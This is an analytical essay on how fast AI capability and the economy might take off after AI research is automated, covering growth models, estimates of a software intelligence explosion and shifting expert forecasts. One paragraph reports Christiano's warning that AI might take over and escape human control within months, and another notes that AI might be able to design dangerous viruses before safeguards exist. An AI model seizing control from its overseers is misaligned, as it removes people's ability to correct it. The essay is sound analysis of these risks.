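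About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. As food became cheap, people spent more of their money on other things, so further improvements in farming now add little to growth. AI could make programming or legal research cheap too, and further improvements in them would then also add little to growth.

The main reply is that AI and robots may go on to automate the remaining tasks. Suppose they take over another tenth of the original work each year, automated work costs nothing, and people move to whatever is left. Output would be 1.11 times its starting level after one year, twice after five, five times after eight and ten times after nine. Annual growth would rise from 11% in the first year to 100% in the ninth, even though the weak links limit it every year.

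This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output doubles over the four years from the second to the sixth, well before it doubles in a single year. If AI and robots took over a third of the work each year instead, output would be 1.5 times its starting level after one year and three times after two. Output would double in the second year without first having doubled over four years, so the takeoff would be fast. The result also depends on how long the last tasks take to automate. If AI took over a tenth of the *remaining* work each year, some work would always be left and output would grow at a steady 11% a year.

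AGI could by definition do the intellectual tasks, but much of the physical work needs robots, which take time to build. If the world had 10 million capable robots and doubled the number every year, it would need nearly seven years to reach a billion. Customers may also still want a person to do some work, such as leading a funeral, and land and energy would stay scarce even if machines did everything. So the weak-link argument is a strong reason to expect the economy to take off years later than AI itself, but a weaker reason to expect that it never will.

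AI research has weak links too. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 analysis by Davidson and three co-authors, which finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks can't be automated for a while. But nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

### How big a software explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the most detailed estimate of takeoff in AI capability. They start from AI that has just automated all AI research, which they picture as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the research to check that new systems are safe. They then run many simulations, choosing values at random from these ranges:

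| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Increase in pace if research labour doubles | 11% | 23% | 52% |
| Years' worth of AI progress before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

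Three years of progress separate GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text, from the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden equate three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in effective training compute, and six years with a millionfold increase. For the six-year case, they use a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a company that began with 30,000 automated experts would end up with 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

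The 60% figure depends less on a runaway than it may seem to. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. If software progress jumped to eight times its old pace and stayed there, the first year would bring eight years' worth of it, or four years of AI progress. In their central case, the pace then rises only slightly, as each doubling of software at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. If r were 0.6, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, but the first year would still bring about a year and a half of AI progress.

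Ten years of progress in one year would require software progress to average 20 times its old pace. An initial eightfold jump from automation would not be enough, so the feedback loop would have to more than double the pace from there. Someone who expects automation to bring a large jump can reject a runaway loop and still expect a takeoff that Bostrom would class as moderate, because whether the loop runs away matters most for the extreme outcomes.

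The evidence for the jump is thin. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five AI researchers, who estimated that automation of this kind would speed up AI progress by two to 20 times. The average was five times, or ten for software alone. A standard economic formula gave 15 times for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of eight, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements. Their model also lets labour replace compute without a ceiling. If the sixfold ceiling suggested by manufacturing data applied, software alone could never bring more than three years of AI progress in a year.

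### How far software can improve

Software can't improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a physicist. Davidson and Houlden estimate in two stages how much room for improvement remains.

One estimate compares the efficiency of AI training with that of human learning. A person's brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient. Both figures are uncertain, so the estimate ranges from 100 to a million times.

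Davidson and Houlden then ask how much more efficient AI learning could be than human learning. The brain has about 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. By the standards of language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size. People also spend most of their time on things unrelated to their profession, often learn from mediocre teaching, and cannot copy what they know directly into other brains. Davidson and Houlden guess a range for each disadvantage and multiply the ranges to get a possible improvement of between 10^4 and 10^14 times. They lower the top of the range to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap.

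The two stages together leave room for software to become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

Davidson and Houlden admit that much of this is guesswork. The largest recorded gain they found was only a hundredfold improvement, over about three years, in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would go beyond a tenfold improvement, which would be about one year's progress.

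The limit also slows progress long before software reaches it, because the model assumes that r falls steadily to zero along the way. In the central case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress then begins to slow. Most people in the field expect this S-curve, and "explosion" describes only its steep part.

### Forecasts from late 2026

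Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation in their September 2026 paper. They find that if r stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Unlike Davidson and Houlden's path, this one has no jump at the start. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, about as it does now, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. In the first year it doubles 3.7 times instead of the usual 2.7, which people could easily mistake for an unusually good year of ordinary progress. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

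Leaving out the jump is cautious, but the later acceleration depends on a much more optimistic assumption. In Chan and colleagues' average across three areas of AI research, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with about 1.2 times in Davidson and Houlden's central value. Since researchers often duplicate one another's work, it would be odd if twice as many of them got more than twice as much done. The two calculations use nearly the same r, so people can agree about r and still disagree widely about takeoff.

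The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives dates, which it has moved both later and earlier. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had just slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Observer reports that in February 2026 the group judged progress to be about two thirds as fast as in the scenario and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved the group's median dates about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

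METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger change in the group's forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's November update, in which all its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected this in about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If both happened in 2027, they would be less than a year apart.

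These forecasts are serious and their reasoning is public, but a median that moves three years in response to one assessment is not very stable. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3 times. If nostalgebraist is right that a single improvement in training explains the acceleration, there is little reason to expect more in 2027. thezvi, who is also very worried, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam objects that influential forecasts predict AI will, by next year, complete tasks that would take people years, although company records show it struggling with much shorter ones.

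Christiano has changed his mind about the danger too. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff, but in September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Thezvi reports that by November he thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and was calling for a pause. His economic test would give no warning of a takeover like this, because AI could take control before it much affected world output.

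### Four combinations

Whether AI self-improvement keeps accelerating is a separate question from how quickly obstacles outside AI research can be overcome. These obstacles include slow experiments, scarce equipment, regulation and the time people take to adopt new technology. The table shows roughly what to expect in each case.

| Case | AI capability | Science | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop runs away and outside problems yield quickly | Far beyond people within months or a few years | Decades of progress in a few years or less, in most fields | Growth soars as robots and factories multiply |
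| The loop runs away but outside problems yield slowly | Far beyond people within months or a few years | Rapid progress in mathematics and software, with medicine waiting for trials | Work on computers changes fast, while physical work holds back total growth |
| The loop does not run away but outside problems yield quickly | Superhuman in more and more fields over several years | Much faster progress in most fields, without a sudden break | Growth rises over a decade or so, probably a slow takeoff on Christiano's test |
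| The loop does not run away and outside problems yield slowly | Superhuman in more and more fields over several years | Better analysis and design, but few early breakthroughs in medicine | Gradual change, as with electricity |

Only the first case is clearly a technological singularity in the broad sense. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers this future probable, with medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and enough wealth to give everyone a billionaire's standard of living. Chan and colleagues allow for the second case. Amodei's 2024 essay was closest to the third, since he expected only a modest effect from self-improvement but thought AI might defeat most diseases within a decade. Narayanan's view fits the fourth.

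In the second case, a superintelligence could design an effective drug years before doctors could prescribe it. Suppose AI surpasses every human expert in January 2028 and designs an effective new drug for scarred lungs the same day. If trials and approval took eight years, about as long as rentosertib is likely to need, doctors could not prescribe the drug until 2036. If better planning and more willing regulators cut that to three years, patients would still wait until 2031. Meanwhile, the same system could prove thousands of theorems and design several generations of successors.

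One forecast shows what can slow progress on an ordinary problem. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecasting system how likely Americans were to have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After about five minutes of research, the system answered 7%, noting that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that any treatment would have to pass large trials and win approval, and that many people wouldn't regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The forecast assumed no transformative AI, so it doesn't refute those who expect it. But greater intelligence would help much more with the viruses than with people's reluctance to use the spray.

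A superintelligence would also work on the outside problems, so the second case might become the first after some years, once the AI had found quicker ways to test drugs and built enough robots. The longer those problems took to solve, the longer people would live with AI that was far ahead of everything else.

### Whether steady progress matters as much

Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people should worry less about which half of such a table they are in. He had already pointed out that steady progress would make AI superhuman in most fields within a few years anyway. If an explosion is possible, he said, people can delay it but probably can't prevent it. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also doesn't think safety research could keep up once an explosion had begun.

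He also doubts that an explosion in capability would bring equally explosive economic growth. A new technology usually becomes worth adopting for a particular use once it reaches a certain standard. Productivity in that use then rises quickly for a while and levels off, as happened when factories adopted electricity. AI might therefore bring many separate bursts of growth, whether its abilities improved smoothly or suddenly.

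Smith's point about the economy is good and fits the weak-link argument. His point about safety is less convincing, because speed determines how much time people have to respond. Chan and colleagues observe that in computer security, AI could strengthen attack and defence at about the same rate. Their example of viruses and vaccines shows why that is less likely in biology. They add that the order of events matters, since AI that can design dangerous viruses might arrive before companies have good safeguards against misuse. Laws and physical defences can take years to set up, so governments would have to start work on them before an intelligence explosion began.

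Suppose that, at the ordinary rate of progress, a dangerous ability would arrive three years after the first clear warning, and that a defence takes two years to build. If progress continues at that rate and work starts at the warning, the defence is ready a year early. If AI makes three years of progress in one, the defence is a year late. The two extra years that Smith considers a small gain would then be enough to finish the defence in time.
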